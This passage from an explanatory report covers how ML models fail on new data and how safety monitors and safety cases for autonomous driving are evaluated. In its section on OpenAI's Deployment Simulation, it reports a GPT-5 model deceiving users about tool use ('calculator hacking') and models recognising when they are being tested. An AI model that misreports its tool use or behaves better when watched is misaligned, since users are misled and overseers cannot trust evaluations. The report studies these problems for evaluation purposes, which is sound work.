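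Pedestrian detectors also changed rank when tested on new datasets. Hasan and colleagues (2021) trained detectors on one driving dataset and tested them on others without retraining. The specialised designs that led the individual benchmarks transferred poorly, and a general-purpose object detector did much better. Hasan and colleagues attributed this to designers fitting details, such as the expected shapes of people, to the popular benchmarks, and to training data with too few pedestrians in too few settings.

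*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* reports the largest recent comparison for traffic signs. The researchers tested on ten public datasets, including GTSRB, and trained 19 models separately for each. They excluded the target dataset from training and, if it covered one country, all other images from its region. The best accuracy on GTSRB was 94.97%, from models trained on a very large collection of signs from elsewhere but none from Germany. Networks trained on GTSRB's own images exceed 99%, so the error rate without local data was at least five times as high. Part of that gap arose because the models without local data had to choose among 454 classes, and because matching labels between countries is imperfect.

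### Models that moved to another hospital

Medicine has the longest record of such tests, because hospitals buy models developed elsewhere. In an influential recent test, Wong and colleagues (2021) evaluated a sepsis alarm that hundreds of hospitals were already using. It was made by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, they found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold they studied, the alarm missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all stays.

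Later studies have found that performance fell by very different amounts on new data. *When Validation Fails* (2025) tested a blood pressure prediction model on 1,060 patients from another hospital database. It measured performance with R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) tested a diabetes model on data from a different health survey, and *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) tested a Thai chest X-ray system at 13 hospitals across the country.

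| Model | Measure | On the original source | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | R² | about 0.24 | −0.024 |
| Diabetes risk | AUC | 0.794 | 0.717 |
| Chest X-ray findings | Mean AUC | 0.994 | 0.970 |

The blood pressure model was weak on its original database and useless at the new hospitals. To test whether missing measurements were to blame, the researchers tried a version that used only measurements available in both databases. It did even worse, falling from 0.214 to −0.115. They concluded that the relationships the model had learned did not carry over, even for inputs that both databases defined in the same way. For lung ultrasound, *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026) found that a model from a single site did far worse on clips from many sources. A different type of probe explained only part of the loss, because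 the model still fell far short when the researchers kept only clips from the same type of probe.

In the diabetes study, the data shifted in several ways at once. The prevalence of diabetes was 18.5% in the first survey and 13.3% in the second. The reported share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 43.8% to 22.3%, but the paper's sensitivity, specificity and prevalence figures imply a smaller fall, from about 36% to 24%. The change in prevalence alone would lower the share from 36% to 28%, so it explains about 70% of the implied fall. The labels also changed, from laboratory tests to self-reports, so flagging someone with undiagnosed diabetes counts as a correct alarm in the first survey and a false alarm in the second.

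Hospitals use the Thai X-ray system at a fixed threshold, so its high AUC is not enough to show that it is robust. At the threshold chosen on the original data, the system caught an average of 82% of the findings in the 13 hospitals, and only 67% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. With 118 such cases, the true figure for atelectasis could be anywhere from about 58% to 75%. The paper attributes the loss of sensitivity to the position of the threshold and argues that the system still separates sick from healthy patients nearly as well as before. That is largely right, although a system with an AUC of 0.970 ranks five times as many pairs of patients in the wrong order as one with an AUC of 0.994. A new threshold could restore much of the sensitivity, but it would also cause more false alarms. Choosing it requires labelled cases from the new hospitals, so the system has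 to be tested where it will be used.

A drop in performance at a new hospital can also mean that its patients are different, and that the model still works as well on the kind of patient it was built for. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separates this explanation from a fault in the model by measuring performance on patients at the new hospital who resemble those in the development data. At four of the hospitals in the study, the ordinary comparison showed a gap that readers would usually count against the model, and the matched comparison could lead to a different conclusion. Knowing which explanation applies helps in deciding what to repair, but a hospital that intends to use the model on everyone still needs the performance figure for all its patients.

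### Does a better score at home mean a better score elsewhere?

A benchmark could still be useful for choosing between models if the model that does best on it also does best on other data, which is often the case. Miller and colleagues (2021) compared many image classifiers on pairs of datasets and found that accuracy on the original and shifted data usually rose together, often almost linearly. Traffic sign models show a similar pattern. Across the 19 models in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, the correlation between accuracy on the ordinary test set and average accuracy on the ten held-out datasets is 0.92.

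For GTSRB alone, however, the correlation is −0.39. Two models that write out the name of the sign did unusually badly there, but excluding them makes the correlation more negative, at −0.58. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, was the best on the ordinary test set and on the other nine targets, but did worse than the plain ResNet50 on GTSRB. The evidence for a true reversal is weak, because the remaining 17 models lie within about one percentage point of each other, or roughly four physical signs on the official test set. Still, a German car maker that picked the model with the best worldwide score would have had no reason to expect the best result on German signs.

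Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions, including a much weaker relationship for images of tumour tissue from a new hospital. Teney and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which the two accuracies moved in opposite directions. They suggested that earlier studies had missed these cases because they compared models already selected for high accuracy on the original dataset. Shortcuts can produce this pattern, since a network that relies more on the hospital's identity scores higher at the old hospitals and lower at the new one.

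Even a perfect correlation only shows how the models rank. A safety requirement limits the failure rate, and a ranking doesn't show whether a model meets that limit. On the new ImageNet test, for example, the models' order hardly changed, but their accuracy fell by more than ten points.

### Replaying real conversations

Unlike a car maker entering a new country, a chatbot developer has records of what people asked the previous version. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, a method from 2026, uses those records to forecast how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour,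 from hateful content to deceiving users about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the rate after release. The forecast needs no reweighting, because the sample already contains each topic about as often as users raise it.

The test covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. In only 13 cases did the real rate of some type of banned content change by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%, with an exact 95% interval of 64% to almost 100%), and OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%, with an interval of 25% to 81%). With misaligned actions such as deception included, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

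A simpler method predicted the rates themselves about as well as the simulation did. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a forecast that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

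The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Changes in what users asked contributed little to the error. The simulated environment differed from the one in which ChatGPT runs, and without that difference the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. A test with the right inputs can therefore still give a wrong result if the model's environment differs from the one in deployment.

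GPT-5.2 also rarely classifies replayed conversations as tests. Williams and colleagues showed it transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It answered yes for 98.9–100% of the transcripts from six groups of standard tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score overstates how safely it will behave with users. The six groups included mathematics and programming exams and did not include the difficult prompts behind the 54% figure, so recognition can't explain that result. Recognising a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in 26.8% of the transcripts from tests for scheming, and in none from the exams.

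OpenAI evaluated its own method, using its own models as graders and private conversations that, it acknowledges, outside evaluators generally cannot get. The researchers fixed the final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes, and later corrected two mistakes that had favoured their method. When they replayed 100,000 public conversations from WildChat instead, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The method picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is far too low to support a safety requirement. With either dataset, a disastrous failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear among a million. OpenAI describes the simulation as a complement to its targeted tests.

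### The interface and the product

Most tests of language models use the application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model. The public mostly uses a website or an app, where the company adds hidden instructions, content filters and web search. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, asked GPT-5.3 Instant the same 401 questions through ChatGPT's website and through the API. The questions came from BBQ, the bias test, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test on safety topics. The researchers asked each question three times in each condition and collected 4,812 answers within one week.

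| Test | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, without web search | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, with web search | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, without web search | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, with web search | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The gaps between the interfaces are small, and on BBQ they were not statistically significant. On SafetyBench, the website scored lower than the API without search (85.9% versus 88.5%) but higher with search, so a team couldn't correct an API score by subtracting a fixed amount. The paper describes website answers on SafetyBench without search as "roughly half as likely" to be correct, but this misreads an odds ratio of 0.53. Turning on search made more difference than changing the interface, lowering the API's SafetyBench score by almost eight points.

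Some of the disagreement was random. On BBQ without search, answers differed 9–10% of the time between two runs through the same interface, and 13% of the time between one run through each interface. When both interfaces searched the web, they rarely relied on the same pages, with an overlap of about 4% on each test. Encarnación and colleagues studied one model on two multiple-choice tests, without logging in to ChatGPT, so the effects may differ in size for other products.

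They recommend testing the product several times as people use it, with the same features switched on. A team developing a road-sign recognition network can do the equivalent by running its test images through the car's image processing and onboard computer instead of the workstation used for development.

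## What changes when the prototype is itself a safeguard?

No test set covers every condition a car will meet, so engineers often add a safeguard that monitors the classifier and rejects outputs that seem unreliable. After a rejection, the car can slow down, alert the driver or use the speed limit stored in its map. Researchers usually test safeguards on the same public datasets as classifiers. The main measurement for a classifier is how often it is wrong, while testing a safeguard requires measuring how many of those wrong answers it catches and how many right answers it also rejects.

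### Errors caught and good answers lost

If a safeguard catches a share c of the model's errors, then

remaining failure rate = model error rate × (1 − c)

If the classifier misreads 1% of benchmark inputs and the safeguard catches 90% of those errors, 0.1% of readings are still wrong and uncaught. If the safeguard catches only 30% of errors on unfamiliar inputs, that share rises to 0.7%, even if the classifier is just as accurate on them. Usually it is less accurate. If thick fog raised the error rate to 10% and lowered the catch rate to 30%, 7% of readings would be wrong and uncaught, 70 times the benchmark rate.

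A safeguard's catch rate is informative only alongside the share of correct outputs it rejects, since a safeguard that rejects everything catches every error. Suppose that the safeguard with the 90% catch rate also rejects 5% of correct readings. Out of 10,000 readings, it catches 90 of the 100 errors and rejects 495 of the 9,900 correct readings, so only 15% of its alarms are justified. Improving the classifier lowers that share. At an error rate of 0.1%, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be justified, and a driver would soon learn to ignore them.

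*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three metrics for evaluating such a safeguard. Safety gain is the benefit from the safeguard, residual hazard is the danger that remains with it in place, and availability cost is the loss of useful performance. If every error counts equally, the values in the example are 0.9%, 0.1% and 4.95% of all readings. The metrics can also give more weight to more dangerous errors, but the team then has to state its assumptions about harm before calculating them.

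### SafeML: comparing distributions

During development, SafeML stores an empirical cumulative distribution function for each feature, such as a pixel's brightness, in each class of the training data. For any value x, this function gives the share of that class's training examples with a feature value of x or less. In operation, SafeML collects a batch of inputs, groups them by the class the model assigned, builds the same functions and measures how far they are from the stored ones. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical gap between two curves. Another, the Wasserstein distance, is the area between them. If the distance is below a threshold, the system accepts the model's predictions. If it is slightly above, the system can collect more data, and if it is far above, it can call an operator.

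The user has to choose the batch size and the threshold, and the threshold study by Farhad and colleagues offers a procedure for both. A power analysis gives the batch size, which is the number of inputs needed to detect a difference of a given size. The threshold starts at the distance between the examples the model misclassified in development and a sample of the training data. The team then raises it in small steps and records how the rates of correct and false alarms change.

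Farhad and colleagues first tried this in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a model had to tell whether a simulated driver was safe, moderate or dangerous. Misclassified examples were much further from the training data than correctly classified ones, with Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances of 0.083 and 0.019 for one of the models. By the power analysis, they needed up to 91 frames per batch, so they added a margin and used 120, or four seconds of driving. They counted a batch as good if the model got at least 80% of its frames right, and as bad only if it got every frame wrong. Most of the distance measures separated good batches from bad ones reasonably well for the moderate driver, but much less well for the dangerous one. The definitions also made the batches easier to separate, because a batch with half its frames wrong counted as neither good nor bad.

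### A good classifier leaves little to catch

On GTSRB, the network was 99.73% accurate and made only about 34 errors, too few for testing SafeML. The researchers therefore left one class of sign out of the model's scope, which lowered the accuracy to 97.5%, or about 316 errors. With a suitable threshold, the distances then completely separated correct and incorrect classifications.

Roughly nine in ten of those errors came from the excluded class, so the experiment mainly tested whether SafeML can detect a type of sign the network wasn't trained on. That ability is useful, but it differs from catching a misclassified stop sign. A monitor that caught every image of the excluded class and none of the original 34 errors would still catch 89% of the errors. The extra errors, about 282 images, come from only nine or ten physical signs. A different excluded class could have given a different result,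 since a new speed limit sign resembles the known speed limit signs far more than a stop sign does.

The comparison was also between a group of errors and a group of correct answers, whereas in a car the two are mixed together. With a 1% error rate, a batch of 120 images contains about one error, which hardly changes the batch's distribution. Used on batches, SafeML is therefore better suited to detecting a change in conditions, such as fog, than a single misread sign.

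A good model makes few errors on which to test any safeguard. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes 126 errors on GTSRB's test set. If a safeguard catches 90% of them, that rate is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, even if the errors are independent. The safeguard could therefore miss 5% to 15% of errors, leaving a failure rate of 0.05% to 0.15%. If the 126 errors fall on only 30 signs, and the safeguard catches all or none of the errors on each sign, the uncertainty grows to about 11 points. For the network with 99.73% accuracy, catching 31 of 34 errors would be compatible with any true catch rate from 76% to 98%.

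Measuring a 90% catch rate to within 2 points requires about 860 independent errors. A classifier that fails on 0.27% of images would need some 320,000 test images for that, 25 times as many as GTSRB has. Researchers can get errors faster by excluding a class, degrading the images or using a weaker model. But the catch rate then applies only to those errors, so the team has to show that the safeguard catches the good model's natural errors equally often before using the rate in the formula.

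### Uncertainty wrappers: an error estimate for each answer

An uncertainty wrapper treats the model as a black box and estimates the probability that each output is wrong, using information about the input such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens. A decision tree uses yes-or-no questions about these conditions to sort inputs into groups, each with a fairly uniform error rate. The developers then run calibration images through the tree, count the model's errors in each group and calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate, which becomes the estimate for every future input in that group. As *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains, the calibration images must represent the intended operating domain and must not have been used to build the tree. A separate check, for example of the car's GPS position, estimates whether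 the model is being used outside that domain.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to successive images of the same sign. The researchers used the 1,307 tracks in GTSRB's training set, because the published test set does not keep the images in sequence. They assigned 522 whole tracks to training, 392 to calibration and 392 to testing. They then used software to add nine kinds of defect to the images, including rain, haze, backlight, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. For calibration and testing, they drew on 2.7 million realistic combinations of conditions based on German weather records and street locations. They made 28 versions of each calibration and test track and took runs of ten consecutive images from them.

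With the defects, the network misclassified 7.89% of the test images, enough to make up for the shortage of errors. A majority vote over all images of a sign seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image. If errors were independent, a vote over ten images would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time, so misreadings of the same sign must be strongly correlated.

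The wrapper accounts for this clustering by using four measures from the history of the readings: how many agree with the vote, how many images there have been, how many different answers the network has given, and how certain the agreeing answers were. It could assign its lowest error estimate, 0.72%, to 65.9% of cases with 99.9% confidence. If the car acted only on those cases and the estimate held, the wrapper would catch at least 91% of the errors that remain after voting, but it would also reject about 31% of correct answers.

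It would be simpler to combine successive readings by multiplying their error probabilities, but this assumes that the errors are independent. Ten readings with a 10% chance of error each would give a combined error probability of one in ten billion. Groß and colleagues compared the methods using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better.

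| Method, after the majority vote | Brier score | Part of the score due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the error probabilities | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Use the highest error probability so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper that uses the history of readings | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

Multiplying gives a better Brier score than taking the highest probability. But it regularly underestimates the chance of an error, which is more dangerous for a car than overestimating it. Taking the highest probability is more cautious and almost never underestimates. The wrapper did best on both measures.

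The 99.9% guarantee needs a qualification because the calibration images show only 392 physical signs. Even with no misreadings, 392 independent trials could not support a bound below about 1.7% at that confidence. The calculation must therefore count different images of the same sign as separate evidence to reach 0.72%. These images aren't pure repetitions, since the simulated conditions vary between versions of a track, but the true bound is probably higher than 0.72%.

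Groß and colleagues also left out the check on the operating domain and kept all the test data inside it. Their results cover nine defects that the developers anticipated. A real car would have to measure such conditions itself, for example with a rain sensor. The results do not show what happens with an unknown type of sign in clear weather. The wrapper could assign one of its lowest error estimates to a misreading of such a sign, because nothing about the image quality would suggest a problem.

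### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews dozens of methods. One of the simplest raises an alarm if the highest probability the classifier gives to any class is low. Others measure how far the network's internal features for a new image are from those for the training images. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its training images, can also serve as a detector because it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly.

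To test a detector, researchers usually mix familiar test images with images from another source and report the AUROC. This is the same measure as the pneumonia network's AUC, and here it is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. It averages over all thresholds, but a car uses only one. The table shows two hypothetical detectors, each with an AUROC of 0.95. Detector A's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for familiar and one for unfamiliar images. Detector B scores 90% of unfamiliar images above every familiar one, but scores the other 10% no differently from familiar images.

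| Familiar images rejected | Unfamiliar images caught by A | Unfamiliar images caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 75% | 90.5% |
| 20% | 93% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% |

If the car can tolerate only 1% false alarms, A misses five times as many unfamiliar images as B, although their AUROC is identical. Hodge and colleagues write that missing few cases matters more than a high AUROC in safety-critical use, and that too many false alarms slow the system and make operators distrust it. They recommend requiring the detector to catch at least a set share of unfamiliar inputs and reject no more than a set share of familiar ones.

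Even this pair of rates doesn't give the c in the formula, because detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge monitors by the wrong predictions they discard, and warns that very good out-of-distribution results can give a false impression of safety. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images and rejects 5% of familiar ones. If half of the classifier's errors occur on familiar images, and the detector is no more likely to reject those than other familiar images, it catches only 50% of all errors. The winning GTSRB committee made all 68 of its errors on known types of sign, filmed on the same drives as the training images.

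*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitor thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, however familiar the input is. This definition avoids penalising a classifier for handling unfamiliar inputs correctly. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should keep working under a black ceiling, but many detectors would raise an alarm.

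### Who chooses the unfamiliar images?

The result of a detector test depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the researchers choose. For a network trained on GTSRB, they could use photographs of animals, or signs with a limit of 40 km/h, which GTSRB doesn't include. The animals look nothing like the training data, so almost any detector will do well on them. A 40 km/h sign differs from known signs by a single digit and is much more likely to appear on a German road. Hodge and colleagues call the gap in performance between images very unlike the training data and images close to it an open challenge. They also report a 2023 comparison in which no method did best on every dataset and model, although simply checking the highest probability did best overall.

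A larger collection of unfamiliar images would make the test harder but would still contain only what its designers thought of. The National Academies conclude that engineers cannot check the assumptions behind novelty detection before deployment. A detector learns from the training data which features matter, so it works only if those data vary in every important way that new inputs will. For example, the network that recognised a wrong-way-driver sign by two of the cars on it made almost no use of the arrow. A detector based on that network's features would probably miss a new sign that differs only in the arrow. The team would need examples of the inputs it failed to anticipate to find all such gaps in advance.

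*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) concludes that developers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on familiar data and rank detectors on a chosen dataset, but cannot give an absolute detection rate for inputs outside the intended scope, because no dataset represents all such inputs. The paper recommends simple checks for known causes of out-of-scope use, because engineers can estimate their effect. Suppose a system is meant only for Germany, half of its out-of-scope use happens abroad, and GPS detects that 99% of the time. The check then catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope use. The 50% is an estimate, but other people can examine and dispute it, whereas a detector's 95% detection rate on animal photographs has no known relation to its detection rate on the road.

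### The case for having a safeguard anyway

Hodge and colleagues argue that autonomous systems need such detectors despite these problems. A safety argument applies only within the operating domain, so the system needs to recognise when it has left that domain. No design team can list everything a car will meet over years of use, and testing before release can't reveal a change that happens later. Detectors also help during development by pointing to gaps in the training data, and after release by selecting images for engineers to examine. A detector with a 30% catch rate can be valuable for both jobs, but as protection against a crash it leaves most of the risk in place.

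*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) shows how a safeguard can supply information that the rest of the system lacks. They simulated a platoon, a line of automated vehicles following one with a human driver. A classifier trained on GTSRB reads the speed limits, and SafeML compares the colours of each image with those of training images of the predicted class. A Bayesian network, a model that links variables through conditional probabilities, combines SafeML's result with the vehicle's speed, the distance to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors. It then assigns probabilities to six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

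In one case, a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h passed a 30 km/h sign that the classifier had read as 60. The speed check used the misread limit and the distance was safe, so neither the speedometer nor the distance sensor could have revealed the error. Without an alarm from SafeML, the most likely state would have been "fully safe", at 42%, with critical failure at only 4%. With the alarm, the probability of critical failure rose to 54%, and the vehicle switched to a simpler form of cruise control. These percentages depend on the probabilities built into the Bayesian network, so they are not measured failure rates.

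The experiment demonstrates the design but provides little evidence of how well SafeML works in it. The main results table lists ten cases. SafeML raised an alarm for all six misread signs, but also for two of the four signs the classifier had read correctly, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues acknowledge occasional misses elsewhere. They don't give a catch rate or a false-alarm rate over the whole test set. The alarm rule is also unclear, because the formula requires a significant difference in only one of three colour channels, while a sentence below it requires all three.

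Arshadizadeh and colleagues describe the switch after a false alarm as "non-disruptive", but that depends on how often it happens. On roads with 240 signs an hour, a false-alarm rate of 5% per sign would cause 12 unnecessary switches an hour. The threshold controls this rate. *Q-SafeML* (Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos, 2025), which adapts SafeML to quantum computing, still lists setting the threshold among the method's challenges.

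### Comparing monitors in the system

Recent comparisons of monitors use measures closer to those a safety engineer needs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates several monitors for a car's perception using the three metrics of Guerin and colleagues, which count unnecessary interventions against a monitor. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three types of monitor on images of runways taken during landing. One type checks the specified operating conditions, another looks for unfamiliar inputs, and the third looks for signs that the model is failing. They judge all three by the same safety-oriented metrics and argue that the types complement each other because each addresses a different threat. For example, a monitor that only checks operating conditions can miss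 a model failure that occurs within them.

A comparison of safety monitors needs safe outputs as well as unsafe ones. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors for driving models that produce both written reasoning and a planned path. Its main set contains safe and unsafe paths, so the researchers can report what share of the unsafe paths each monitor catches and what share of its alarms are justified. A second, more difficult set has no safe paths, and the researchers report only the number of alarms on it. A monitor that always raised an alarm would get the highest possible count on that set.

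A team can learn more by running the same simulated drives with and without the safeguard. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes this approach. Comparing the results shows how many dangerous situations the safeguard prevented, how often it intervened unnecessarily, and whether the fallback is safe. Braking hard after a false alarm, for example, can cause a collision that would not have happened without the safeguard.

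Such a test has to measure how long the safeguard takes to respond. The driving models in *Drive the Thoughts* produce ten plans a second, so the researchers compare each monitor's delay with that rate. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on out-of-distribution detection report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case. If a monitor flags a misread stop sign only after the car has passed it, the team should count that error as missed.

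## What evidence must be added before deployment?

Test results for a classifier and its safeguard cover only parts of a car, and somebody still has to decide whether the whole car is safe enough to use. In many safety-critical industries, that decision rests on a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) follows a common definition, under which a safety case sets out an organised argument and the evidence behind it to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The argument divides a claim about the system into smaller claims until a test, analysis or review can support each one.

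For the car in this example, the top claim might be that it fails to stop for at most one stop sign in 1,000 on German roads in daylight. This claim depends on further claims that the camera and detector find each sign in time, the classifier labels it correctly, the brakes respond, and the car detects when it has left its operating domain. A GTSRB score supports only the claim about the classifier, and only if the benchmark's pictures resemble those the car's detector will crop. Even a perfect score is too weak for this target, because the resulting 0.71% bound is about seven times the failure rate the top claim allows from all causes combined.

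### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Each of its six stages produces a written piece of the safety argument.

| Stage | What the team does | For the stop-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out which of the system's safety requirements depend on the component | The car must recognise a stop sign early enough to stop |
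| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable limits on performance and robustness | Limits on missed and false stop signs, in fog as well as clear weather |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks three separate datasets | Images for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, tests them and records the reason for each choice | A log of the networks tried and the thresholds chosen |
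| 5. Verification | Has people independent of development test the chosen model | A test on signs the developers have never seen |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model and tests the whole system | Simulated and real approaches to stop signs |

The stages form a loop. If verification shows that the classifier fails in fog, the team may have to collect more foggy images, or go back and restrict the car to clear weather. Other parts of the system can also reduce how well the classifier must perform. A map that lists stop signs does this, and a driver can too, provided that the team allows for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

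AMLAS covers only the machine learning component. The tolerable risk and the system's safety requirements are set outside AMLAS, and their correctness is an explicit assumption in the safety argument. If a hazard is missing from the vehicle analysis, even a flawless argument about the classifier will not cover it.

A public benchmark can enter at the third stage. Hawkins and colleagues allow teams to reuse existing data if they record why the data suit the new use and what they have assumed. In their road-sign example, 43 classes of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction give 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations to check for coverage. GTSRB shows about 1,700 physical signs. If the camera caught each sign in a single combination, the dataset covers at most about a tenth of the combinations, and it covers none of those at night. Hawkins and colleagues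 accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems, but they require the team to list the gaps and explain why each is tolerable.

### Why outsiders make the verification data

Developers repeatedly test candidate models on the internal test data, so those data gradually shape the model. The verification data are used only after the developers consider the model ready for release, and AMLAS requires that the developers know nothing about them. Hawkins and colleagues explain that a developer who knows the model fails on a particular image can add that image to the training set and find a version that gets it right, without fixing the wider weakness that the image exposed.

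Developers collect data to teach a model normal driving, whereas verifiers should look for realistic ways to make it fail, such as a stop sign in fog and low light with a branch across it. Such combinations are rare in ordinary recordings. Developers who forgot to collect images of snow-covered signs for training will probably forget them for the test as well, so verification should be separate from development. This separation should increase with the danger, from using test data recorded at another hospital to using a verification team from another organisation.

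GTSRB's test set fails this condition because anyone can download the images and labels. A team can promise not to look at them, but an assessor cannot confirm that the team kept its promise. In AMLAS terms, a public benchmark can therefore serve as development or internal test data, but the team has to obtain its verification data elsewhere.

### SMIRK: a complete safety case for a narrow world

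In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) carried out all six stages of AMLAS for SMIRK, a prototype that brakes for pedestrians. They published the code, the data and the 34 artefacts that AMLAS prescribes, from the description of the operating environment to the test logs. They believe this is the first complete and open safety case of its kind.

SMIRK uses radar to detect objects ahead. If the car would hit an object within four seconds, a neural network examines the camera image for a pedestrian. When it finds one, a safety cage checks the detection. The cage uses an autoencoder to reject images unlike the training data and simple rules to reject impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force. The cage is there to prevent the car from braking hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, such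 as a traffic cone, because the driver can do almost nothing when that happens. The other hazard is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake.

The operating domain is deliberately narrow: single-lane country roads between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. All the images came from a commercial driving simulator. Scripts ran 616 scenarios with each of eight human figures, and 20 with each of five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes. Borg and colleagues used the data from three human figures for development, two for internal testing and three for verification. One company led the model's development, and engineers from another led its verification.

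The table shows the main results on the verification data. The score in the first row is a percentage of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3%.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
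| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% (3% in the test report) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

On the independent data, the detector breaks the limit on false detections without the cage. The cage reduces false detections by a factor of 14 but increases misses at close range from 165 to 2,927 images. In the developers' internal test, the cage had raised misses only from 0.28% to 0.31%.

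In the published tables, all 2,762 additional misses happened within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them (92%) were of the only adult man in the verification data, a construction worker. The development data contained no figure in work clothes, so the autoencoder probably treated his clothes as an anomaly. If the three figures appear about equally often at that range, the system missed him in roughly 9% of the images that showed him, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for him. SMIRK braked in all four system tests that featured him, but four tests are too few to rule out a problem of this size.

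Borg and colleagues ran system tests of the finished prototype, SMIRK, in a simulated car. They chose 25 of 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios so that each pair of conditions would occur at least once, and added 13 scenarios with plain shapes. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one collision, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 metres a second, and the car hit them at almost full speed. No perception system could have prevented that collision from that distance. Both runs count as passes because the requirement was to begin braking.

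Several of the lessons concern simulated data. A simulated scene contains only what somebody puts in it, and the detector was trained on almost no objects other than pedestrians. A real road would have many others, such as dogs, bins and advertising boards. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, which might have affected the system tests. The autoencoder was so unreliable at close range that the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. The team also needed long discussions to agree on what a false positive was, because the usual metric counts the detection of a real pedestrian as a false positive if the box around them fits badly.

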